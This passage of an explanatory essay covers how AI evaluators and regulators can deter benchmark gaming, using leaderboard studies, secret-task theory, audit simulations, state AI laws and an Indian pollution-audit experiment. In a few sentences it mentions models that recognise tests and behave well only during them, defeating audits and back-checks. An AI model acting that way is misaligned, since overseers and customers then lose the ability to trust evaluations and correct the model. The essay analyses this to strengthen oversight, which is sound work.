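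To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two copies of the same model without telling the site they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance alone can explain the difference. But a developer who could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

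The researchers' simulations also show a gain from private testing, but the paper gives conflicting figures for its size. In one passage, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 adds about 50. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has described a similar practice there. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, no single model produced all the scores that Meta published.

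Luck inflates the top score even if every developer submits only one version, because the leader is usually a model that was both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect on 14 benchmarks. Correcting for luck lowered the leader's score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. On 12, the data could not separate the leader from at least one other model. The largest correction was 3.86 points, on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the top tier.

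Keeping the tasks secret doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can test 27 versions and pick the luckiest without knowing any of the tasks. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend instead that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

### Training for the test

Tuning to the test means changing a system so that it scores well on what the evaluator tests, without matching gains elsewhere. Singh, Nan and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain this way. They trained several copies of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Increasing that share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

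Some developers have far more of this data than others. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt that users send to that model. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. Entering more versions also brings in more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three. These figures show that companies had an opportunity to tune their models, but they don't show whether any particular company did.

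A cruder method is to train on the test questions themselves. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of 1,670 questions about Thai law, cites an earlier study, GSM1k, in which several families of models did up to 13 percent worse on a privately rebuilt version of a public arithmetic test. *NitiBench+* includes a similar check. It publishes one set of questions, keeps a similar set secret for the leaderboard and holds the rest in reserve. For the first 13 models, scores on the public and secret sets differed by at most 0.16 points, so a much larger gap for a future model would suggest that its developer had trained on the published questions.

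The same comparison can expose tuning in a competition. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares scores on a public leaderboard with scores on a hidden test for AI agents that help run industrial equipment. An entry that repeatedly reviewed and rewrote its answers scored 18 points lower on the hidden test, and one with explicit instructions not to make things up scored 26 points lower. Another entry rose from 45.45 to 63.64. These scores equal 5/11 and 7/11, so a gap of about 18 points may reflect a difference of two tasks, and luck could explain part of these changes.

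Comparing a public set with a similar private one can't reveal every kind of tuning. A developer might train a model heavily on exam-style questions about Thai law without seeing the benchmark. The model would do equally well on both sets but might still give poor advice to a client with an unusual problem.

Combining many tests into one ranking offers some protection. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats such a ranking as an election, with the datasets as voters and the models as candidates. Its method calculates exactly how many datasets in a given collection a developer would have to train on to come first. That number depends partly on how the organizers combine the scores, so they can choose a rule that is harder to exploit.

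### How small a leak defeats the contract

Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract separates developers who can learn about their system from those who can't, but a small leak of test tasks can defeat it. The following original calculation adds a leak to the one-day weather example with a reward of 280 and a fine of 600.

Suppose an evaluator will draw one task at random from a private pool, and the developer must rule out either a pass or a failure. The system passes either 1/3 or 2/3 of the tasks in the pool. An informed developer can pay 20 to run internal tests that point to the correct rate three times out of four. Without a leak, an informed developer who starts out undecided between the two rates expects to gain 10, while an ignorant developer who tosses a coin expects to lose 20.

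Now suppose the ignorant developer learns the drawn task beforehand with probability L. The developer can run the system on the task, see whether it passes, rule out the other result and keep the full 280 (assuming that the system performs the same way again). If the task doesn't leak, the developer tosses a coin as before. The expected payoff is

280L − 20(1 − L) = −20 + 300L,

which is positive once L exceeds 1/15. If the pool holds 600 tasks and the developer has seen 40 of them, the contract just breaks even. One more leaked task makes it profitable, although the developer still knows nothing useful about the system.

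The evaluator could respond by changing the reward, u, and the fine, d. If informed developers don't use leaked tasks, the contract attracts them and deters ignorant ones only if

5d/12 + 20 ≤ u < (1 − L)d/2.

The left side is what an undecided informed developer expects to pay in fines and testing costs, and the right side is what an ignorant developer expects to pay in fines. The fine must therefore be larger than 240/(1 − 6L).

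| Chance that the drawn task leaks | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 |
| 1/15 | 400 |
| 1/10 | 600 |
| 3/20 | 2,400 |
| 1/6 or more | no fine is large enough |

Once L reaches 1/6, a larger fine can't help. Internal testing reduces an informed developer's risk of the fine by one sixth, from 1/2 to 5/12, and the leak reduces an ignorant developer's risk by at least as much at no cost.

The less informative honest testing is, the smaller the leak a contract can tolerate, so contracts are most fragile when the developer's claim is hardest to check. If internal tests always revealed the correct pass rate, the contract could tolerate any leak below 1/3. If the possible pass rates were 49% and 51%, and the tests were right three times out of four, a leak of 1% would defeat it.

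If informed developers use leaked tasks too, the evaluator can still separate the two groups by lowering the reward. With a leak of 1/2 and a fine of 600, any reward of at least 135 but below 150 would work. But under those terms an undecided informed developer who refused to look at leaked tasks would expect to lose at least 120, so the evaluator would drive away the honest developers.

Suppose the prompts on Chatbot Arena had formed a fixed pool from which an evaluator later drew a task. Based on Cohere's share of those prompts, the leak would have been just below 1/15 with one version on the site and above 1/6 with three. The real leak is smaller because users keep writing new prompts.

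### Scoring one secret task

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, ask how an evaluator can encourage developers to improve their models broadly when the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter. In their model, F is the set of all such tasks, μ(f) is the importance of task f to society, and f(θ) is the score that a model θ would earn on it. Society wants the highest weighted average of all the scores,

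Σ μ(f) × f(θ),

while the developer wants the highest published score.

Suppose the evaluator publishes a fixed benchmark covering coding and mathematics but hasn't thought to test medical advice. A developer who cares only about the score has no reason to improve medical advice, and will make it worse if that helps with coding. Truong and colleagues prove that for any published fixed benchmark that omits some tasks, there are circumstances in which the developer's best choice isn't society's best. They don't prove that this always happens or that the loss is large. If training for coding also improved medical advice, a public benchmark could work well.

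They propose that the evaluator keep its tasks secret, draw one at random and publish the model's score on it. The developer will then try to do well on every task that might come up, giving more attention to those that seem more likely. These can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. A developer who knows that medical advice matters, and thinks the evaluator might test it, has a reason to improve the model's medical advice.

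The benefit comes from the developer's uncertainty about the evaluator's collection of tasks, not from drawing a task at random. If the developer knew the collection, the expected score on one random task would equal the average score over all of them, so the developer would train exactly as if the evaluator had published the benchmark.

The main theorem limits society's loss, or regret, which is how far the developer's model falls short of the best possible one:

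regret ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π).

B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any single task. TV is total-variation distance, and π describes the developer's beliefs about which tasks the evaluator might draw. Suppose society cares equally about coding and medical advice, and scores run from 0 to 1, so B is at most 1. If the developer expects coding with probability 55% and medical advice with 45%, the distance is 0.05 and the regret is at most 0.2.

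Even without the theorem, regret can't exceed B, because no choice of model changes the score on any task by more than B. The theorem is therefore informative only if the distance is below 1/4. An evaluator can't easily check this condition, because it depends on what the developer privately expects.

### How the secret wears off

A developer whose models face the same evaluator every week gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test. Truong and colleagues suppose that the evaluator draws k tasks in each round and that the developer sees them afterwards. After t rounds the developer has seen m = kt tasks. If the developer's beliefs matched society's priorities at the start, and the evaluator never changes how it chooses tasks, then

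regret ≤ 4B × m/(m + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks in the whole pool. With 400 tasks in the pool and four drawn each week, the limit after ten weeks is 4B × 40/440, or about 0.36B.

This limit reaches B, and so becomes uninformative, once m is a third of |F|. In the example, that happens in the 34th week. If the evaluator drew 32 tasks a week, it would happen in the fifth. A more careful proof replaces the 4 with a 2, which keeps the limit informative until the evaluator has revealed as many tasks as the pool holds. Once the limit is uninformative, the regret may still be small, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

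The proof also assumes that the developer holds its initial beliefs firmly, as if they already rested on |F| observations. A developer that learned faster from the early rounds would start to specialize sooner.

The evaluator can slow this down by revealing fewer tasks, or respond by finding what its tests leave out. In the model, the evaluator finds one gap per round, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and moves a share ρ of the benchmark's weight toward tasks like the missing one. If ρ is 0.1, the part of the loss due to the original gaps shrinks by 10% per round and falls below a tenth of its starting value after 22 rounds. Because the evaluator finds gaps partly by chance, some misalignment generally remains.

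Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators could find gaps through incident reports, reviews of their coverage and user complaints. In their example, users try tasks at random and complain more often about worse failures. That may describe poor translations or faulty code, but it is less convincing for safety failures that are rare or that users can't recognize.

### A simulated developer with eight skills

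Truong and colleagues tested their model on data from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depends on each of eight underlying skills. They then simulated a pool of 400 tasks and an evaluator who knew about only four of the skills. The evaluator could choose only from the 90 tasks that depend on those four skills alone. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills, so it could improve at one only by getting worse at another.

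The developer fell short of society's best result when the evaluator published its tasks, no matter how many it published. When the evaluator instead scored one secret task, a developer came close to that result if it knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks to learn from. Developers that knew about fewer skills did worse.

Over 200 rounds without correction of the evaluator's coverage, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. The total loss varied by a factor of about 90 across the settings and was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected its coverage slowly. The researchers say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

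Only the structure of the tasks comes from real data. The developer's behavior follows from the researchers' assumptions. An important one is that the developer expects questions about skills the evaluator doesn't know exist. But a developer who has read an evaluator's past reports may guess fairly well which skills it doesn't test. The researchers also assume that every improvement on a task is genuine, so their model doesn't cover systems that recognize a test and behave differently during it.

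### Forecasters who don't know the test

In the economists' models of forecasting, too, how well secrecy works depends on whether the test surprises the forecaster. In Olszewski and Sandroni's two-day example, the tester has to pass a true expert only three times in eight, and surprise lowers an ignorant forecaster's worst-case chance of passing from about 3/8 to at most 2/8.

Over two days, the weather has four possible histories. The tester secretly picks one, say "rain, rain", and rejects a theory only if that history occurs and the theory gave it a probability below 5/8. A true expert therefore passes with a probability of more than 3/8. No theory can give a probability of at least 5/8 to more than one history. So whatever lottery an ignorant forecaster uses to choose a theory, at least one history has no more than a 2/8 chance of being given that much probability. A tester who knew the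 lottery would pick that history, which limits the forecaster's chance of passing to 2/8 if it occurs.

A forecaster who worked out how the tester chooses could adjust the lottery and undo this advantage. The tester would then want to change the method, and the forecaster would want to change the lottery again, which is why the game has no equilibrium.

The same reasoning gives a much larger gap over ten days. Ten days have 1,024 possible histories, and a theory can give a probability of 5% or more to at most 20 of them. So in any lottery over theories, at least one history has less than a 2% chance of being given a probability of 5% or more. Suppose the tester picked such a history and, if that history occurred, rejected every theory that had given it less than 5%. This test would fail true experts less than 5% of the time. The forecaster's worst-case chance of passing would be below 2%,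 compared with almost 95% for a forecaster who knew the test.

That comparison overstates the value of secrecy, because the test can catch the forecaster only if one particular history out of 1,024 occurs. A forecaster who considers that history unlikely has little reason to worry. Even a forecaster who does worry can learn the tester's habits if they meet repeatedly, as the developer learns about the evaluator's tasks in Truong and colleagues' model.

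### Audits on secret dates

An evaluator can also keep the dates of its tests secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure about its system in each of 12 rounds. The figure might be the share of complaints that the system handles correctly. An auditor checks four of the rounds and compares the report with the true value. The auditor flags the report if the gap is larger than

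1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the reported share and n is the number of cases behind it. For a share of 50% and 1,000 cases, the auditor tolerates a gap of about 3 percentage points.

The simulated company tries to overstate its figure by 5 points. If it knows the audit dates, it reports honestly on those dates and overstates on the other eight, and the auditor never catches it. If the auditor draws the dates at random and keeps them secret, the company has to guess them. The researchers tried a company that always overstates and one that reports honestly only on four guessed dates. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, usually by the third or fourth round.

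It isn't surprising that guessing failed, since the company must guess all four dates correctly to escape, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12. A company that overstated its figure in only one round would do better, escaping two times out of three, and one that did so in two rounds would escape 42% of the time. Secret dates therefore limit how often a company can misreport without much risk, but they don't rule out an occasional false report. Burnat and Davidson didn't look for the company's best strategy, because their model includes no payoffs for either side.

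Secret audit dates also don't help against a company that weakens its evidence. In another simulation, the company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The auditor's tolerance then grew to nearly 10 points, so an overstatement of 5 points passed every check and would have passed even an audit in every round. A rule requiring at least 500 cases exposed the company at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company with only 100 cases to report.

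These results all come from a simulation with invented companies, which assumes that the auditor can determine the true value exactly. The researchers based the timing on the European Union's rules for large online platforms, but they chose several other numbers to bring out the effects they wanted to study.

AI developers could do the same by running a more cautious version of a model whenever they expected a test. An evaluator can surprise them only if it can use the model without asking them first, for instance as an ordinary customer. If an evaluator tests an unreleased model during a short period arranged by the developer, it can keep the tasks secret, but the developer still knows when the test will happen.

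### What secrecy costs

Secrecy lasts longer if the evaluator reveals fewer tasks, but a score based on a few tasks is noisy. If scores have a standard deviation of σ across tasks, the average of k randomly drawn tasks has a standard deviation of about σ/√k. Truong and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for balancing this noise against the harm from leaks:

k = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

For a pool of 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a σ of 0.5 (the maximum for scores between 0 and 1), the formula gives an optimum of three or four tasks per round. The published score would have a standard deviation of 25 to 29 percentage points. Such a score might still encourage a developer to improve the model broadly, but customers and regulators could learn very little from it about how good the model is. The formula also weights noise and misalignment equally, which a safety evaluator might not want.

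A "task" in this model can contain thousands of questions. An evaluator could secretly choose four kinds of dangerous request and test each thoroughly. The results for those four kinds would be precise, but a claim about dangerous requests in general would still depend on which four the evaluator chose.

Replacing leaked tasks can be expensive. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that he had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 100 tasks would cost $5 million to $10 million. Each task would lose much of its value once a developer recorded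 it or somebody fixed the flaw.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can also reduce public accountability. Outsiders can't check whether secret tasks are fair or whether the evaluator scored the answers correctly. They also have to trust that no developer has seen the tasks, which is harder when a developer has helped to pay for the test. OpenAI invested in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and, according to *The Benchmark Trap*, used its results to advertise the o3 model in late 2024. Outsiders would find it hard to rule out that OpenAI trained the model on the problems, although the investment and advertising don't show that it did.

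Chatbot Arena's users kept supplying new prompts, but its problems came largely from secrecy about how many versions each company had tested and which scores it had withdrawn. An evaluator can hide its tasks and test dates and still publish its rules, the number of attempts and every score. It can also release a sample of similar questions, as NitiBench+ does, so that outsiders can judge the questions' quality. But every released question gives developers a better idea of what to expect, so an evaluator can safely publish more only if it keeps finding new kinds of task.

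## Whether real payments and penalties are large enough

The contracts that screen out ignorant experts are designed for a tester who sets the payment, can make the fine as large as necessary, and lets experts decline. An outside evaluator of AI controls neither the payment nor the fine. Developers can usually decline to be evaluated, but one US state will require audits from 2028.

### Who sets the reward

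Evaluators don't pay developers for making claims. More often, developers pay evaluators, although some evaluators refuse the money. A developer's reward for a good result comes from customers, investors and the public. OpenAI, for example, used o3's FrontierMath results to advertise the model.

A regulator who can't change this reward has to base the fine on its size. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's one-day example, the fine must be more than twice the reward to deter an expert who guesses. But it can't be so large that it drives away an undecided expert, who still pays it 5/12 of the time after learning more.

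Suppose the research costs a developer $10 million and a good result is worth $100 million. The fine must be above $200 million but no higher than $216 million. If a good result is worth $1 billion, the range is about $2 billion to $2.4 billion. If it is worth $60 million or less, no fine works, because any fine that deters guessers also deters undecided developers who would have done the research. The regulator therefore needs a good estimate of how much each developer would gain from a good result.

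### What the fines punish

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on advanced AI. Their fines apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
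| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Failing to publish or submit a required document | Fined | Fined | Fined |
| Failing to report a serious safety incident | Fined | Fined | Fined |
| Breaking the company's own safety framework | Fined | Fined | Fined |
| Making certain false or misleading statements | Fined | Fined | Fined |
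| Skipping an annual independent audit | No audit required | No audit required | Fined |

Most of these fines do not depend on whether a claim about a model is true. For example, a company can owe a fine for reporting an incident late even if everything it has said about its models is correct. New York also charges $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information in a separate filing, but according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), this filing covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts.

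The rule on false statements comes closest to a falsification contract. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages that risk, and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The rule would not normally cover an exaggerated claim that a model has graduate-level reasoning.

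All three laws also exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) has the exemption in almost the same words as California's law. Under the state laws, a developer whose well-researched safety claim turns out to be wrong would probably owe nothing. A falsification contract has no such exemption, however careful the forecast was.

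The exemption could still encourage developers to learn. A developer that had never tested for a danger might sincerely believe its model was safe, but would find it hard to show that saying so was reasonable. A fine for careless claims may even suit an evaluator better than a fine for claims that turn out wrong through bad luck. But the state must investigate what the developer knew and did before it can impose such a fine, whereas the tester in the economic model only has to observe whether an event happens.

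### How far the fines fall short

If learning the truth about a system costs $10 million, the fine in the one-day example must exceed $120 million. In each of the three states, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a hundredth of that. A $1 million fine could be large enough for the contract to work only if learning the truth cost less than about $83,000, and a $3 million fine only if it cost less than $250,000. To owe more than $120 million under the New York or Illinois law, a developer would have to commit at least 41 violations and pay the maximum for each.

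Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York reduced its maximum fines under the RAISE Act from $10 million and $30 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a similar cut from $10 million during the passage of SB 53, when legislators also added the good-faith exemption. Even a $30 million fine would support the contract only if learning cost less than $2.5 million.

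These figures also assume that a developer always pays when its claim fails. But only the state's attorney general can seek the main fines, and the developer pays only if the attorney general wins the case. If that happened for one failed claim in ten, a $1 million fine would deter a developer about as much as a $100,000 fine it was sure to pay.

Rare harms make the problem worse. In the example, learning cuts the risk of a fine by about 8 percentage points. Suppose careful testing would instead cut the chance of a catastrophe, and so of a fine, from 1% to 0.5%. The fine would then have to exceed $2 billion for the drop in expected fines to cover $10 million of testing.

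The state fines may work better for publishing documents and reporting incidents, the duties that make up most of these laws. These duties cost far less than discovering a rare fault, so a smaller fine can make compliance worthwhile. Legislators designed the laws mainly to make developers more transparent, not to screen out those who don't understand their own models.

### Lawsuits and lost reputation

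A developer whose model caused serious harm might face costs much larger than a fine. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, while California's has no comparable statement. But victims may still be able to sue under other laws. New York's act, for example, leaves existing rights and remedies intact (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026).

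If a catastrophe happened, a 10% chance of paying $1.2 billion in damages would cost the developer as much, on average, as a certain fine of $120 million. Damages on that scale are plausible for an incident that meets the laws' definition of a catastrophe. But victims would have to show that the developer was legally responsible, and the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was to blame. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, so it may care little about the difference between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse.

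Lawsuits over injuries also depend on harm rather than on a false claim. If a developer merely guesses that its model is safe and the guess turns out to be right, no one is injured and no one has a reason to sue. If the harm takes years to appear, the developer may discount the eventual cost, much as an expert in the swan contract discounts a distant fine.

A developer can lose its reputation, and sales with it, without a court case. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose $120 million if its sales fell by 24% for one year. A company with $50 billion would lose as much if its sales fell by only 0.24%. The risk to reputation could therefore discipline the largest developers even where a $1 million fine would not.

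A false claim loses a developer customers only if they learn it was false and care enough to leave. Some false claims may even attract customers. For example, a developer might release a model without the stricter safeguards that would have made it less useful, then falsely claim that it has few safety problems. The Belfer Center found few public responses to adverse evaluations, so bad results may not put developers under much pressure.

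### When developers cannot decline

A compulsory audit can't screen out ignorant developers by getting them to refuse. The ignorant expert in the one-day example refuses the test because they would lose 20 on average by guessing. If refusing carried a penalty of 50, that expert would take the test and guess. Informed and ignorant experts would then both participate, so the tester couldn't distinguish them by whether they took the test.

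Making the test compulsory doesn't remove the incentive to learn, since an undecided expert still does better by buying the signal than by guessing. A compulsory audit can also detect false claims, deter developers from making them, and inform the public about every developer it covers, not just those that volunteer.

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An earlier version of California's bill would have required them from 2030, but the final law doesn't. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results.

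The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer's duties include not making false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor may have to examine some of the developer's claims. But the act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, and a developer that faithfully follows a weak safety framework could receive a good report.

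Auditors can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict their notes and make them work on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fears a bad report more than a fine can still skip the audit and pay up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

### Changing who the auditor works for

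Gujarat, an industrial state in India, had required independent audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. As under the Illinois law, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Gujarat also had safeguards that Illinois lacks, such as a rule that a factory could not use the same auditor for more than three consecutive years. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and a factory that filed no report risked closure.

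Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this system had largely failed. They had independent engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. For one important air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors placed 73% of factories just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors had apparently not taken all the measurements.

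The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly chose about half to continue under the old system. For the others, they changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
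- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits known as back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

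The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the average reduction comes from a few extreme readings in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

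Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. With back-checks alone, they would still have a reason to please the factories that might rehire them.

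### From factories to AI developers

The Illinois law deals with only part of this conflict of interest. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's findings may still go easy on a developer, hoping to be hired next year. Assigning auditors at random would remove that motive. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, so a legislature could use a similar charge to pay auditors from a central pool.

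However, AI has far fewer qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, and each only needed to know how to take standard measurements. An auditor assigned at random to an AI developer might lack the skills to examine its models. But there are also few large developers, so a regulator could back-check every audit instead of one in five.

Back-checks carry over best to measurements that somebody can repeat. A second evaluator could run the same kind of test on the same version of a model and compare failure rates. A judgment that catastrophic risk is "very low" is much harder to back-check, because two competent auditors could honestly disagree and no measurement would soon show which was right.

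Back-checks also wouldn't expose a model that recognizes tests and behaves well in all of them. The factory audits had a milder version of this problem, since factory staff knew when the auditor was coming and could run the pollution controls that day. An unannounced visit solves this only if the staff can't tell they are being observed.

Gujarat's regulator could also impose penalties more severe than a $1 million fine would be for a large AI company. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories. Better information gave it more reason to use these powers. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, or even to environmental regulation in other countries.

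### How testing reduces the penalty needed

Even an imperfect test can make a small fine more effective. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system. The developer earns $4 million if it makes the system safe and $10 million if it skimps on safety. Without a test, the penalty would have to exceed $6 million to make safety more profitable, even if the harm always came to light after the sale.

Now suppose the hospital first runs a test that safe systems always pass and that catches half of unsafe ones. A developer that fails loses the sale and earns nothing. If the penalty after a sale is F, the developer expects

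½ × ($10 million − F)

from cutting corners. This is less than $4 million if F is above $2 million, so the test has reduced the necessary penalty by two thirds. With a fine of only $1 million, the test would have to catch about 56% of unsafe systems. If it caught more than 60%, the lost sale would be enough without any fine.

The hospital has to commit to running the test. If it trusts developers to be honest, it will be tempted to skip the test to save money, and developers who expect it to do so will cut corners. Paying a tester in advance solves this problem, and a law that makes testing compulsory can too. Either may be much easier to arrange than a $6 million penalty.

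The hospital must also refuse to buy a system that fails. Otherwise, the test does not lower the necessary penalty. The same is true if unsafe systems can recognize the test and always pass. An evaluator can therefore make up for weak fines only if the test catches a good share of bad systems and a customer or regulator will act on the result.

### Paying a forecaster to keep looking

A tester can also encourage learning without fines by rewarding accurate forecasts. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, Li and Libgober (2023) study how to design such a reward when research takes time. Their forecaster searches for evidence, such as a red flag in a company's accounts, and decides in each period whether to put more effort into the search. The tester can't see the effort or the evidence. The reward has a fixed maximum value, like a professional endorsement, and depends on the forecaster's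 report and the eventual outcome.

A developer has less reason to keep searching for a flaw the longer it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw that will cause a public incident. Each month of searching costs the developer $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The developer earns a reward for correctly predicting whether an incident will happen.

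The first month of searching raises the chance of a correct prediction by 10 percentage points, so searching is worthwhile if the reward exceeds $10 million. After five months without a discovery, the chance that the flaw exists has fallen to about 25%. Another month would raise the chance of a correct prediction by only about 5 points, so the reward must exceed about $20 million for the developer to keep searching.

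It might seem that the tester should ask for regular reports and adjust the reward as the forecaster's beliefs change. But a change that strengthens the incentive to search in one month can weaken it in another. Li and Libgober prove that a single report at the end, with a well-chosen reward, produces as much searching as any more elaborate contract in three cases:

- Finding nothing doesn't change the forecaster's beliefs.
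- Any discovery reveals the outcome with certainty.
- The forecaster can make only one kind of discovery, which always points the same way.

The search for a flaw fits the last two cases. If internal tests could also produce strong but inconclusive evidence that the model was safe, regular reports might increase effort. An embedded evaluator could collect these reports more easily than an outsider who sees the developer only once.

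This approach suits a compulsory audit because it is designed to make forecasters put in effort rather than to sort good forecasters from bad ones. But someone has to withhold the reward until the outcome is known. An AI developer that has already released its model may have earned most of the money before anyone can tell whether its prediction was right.
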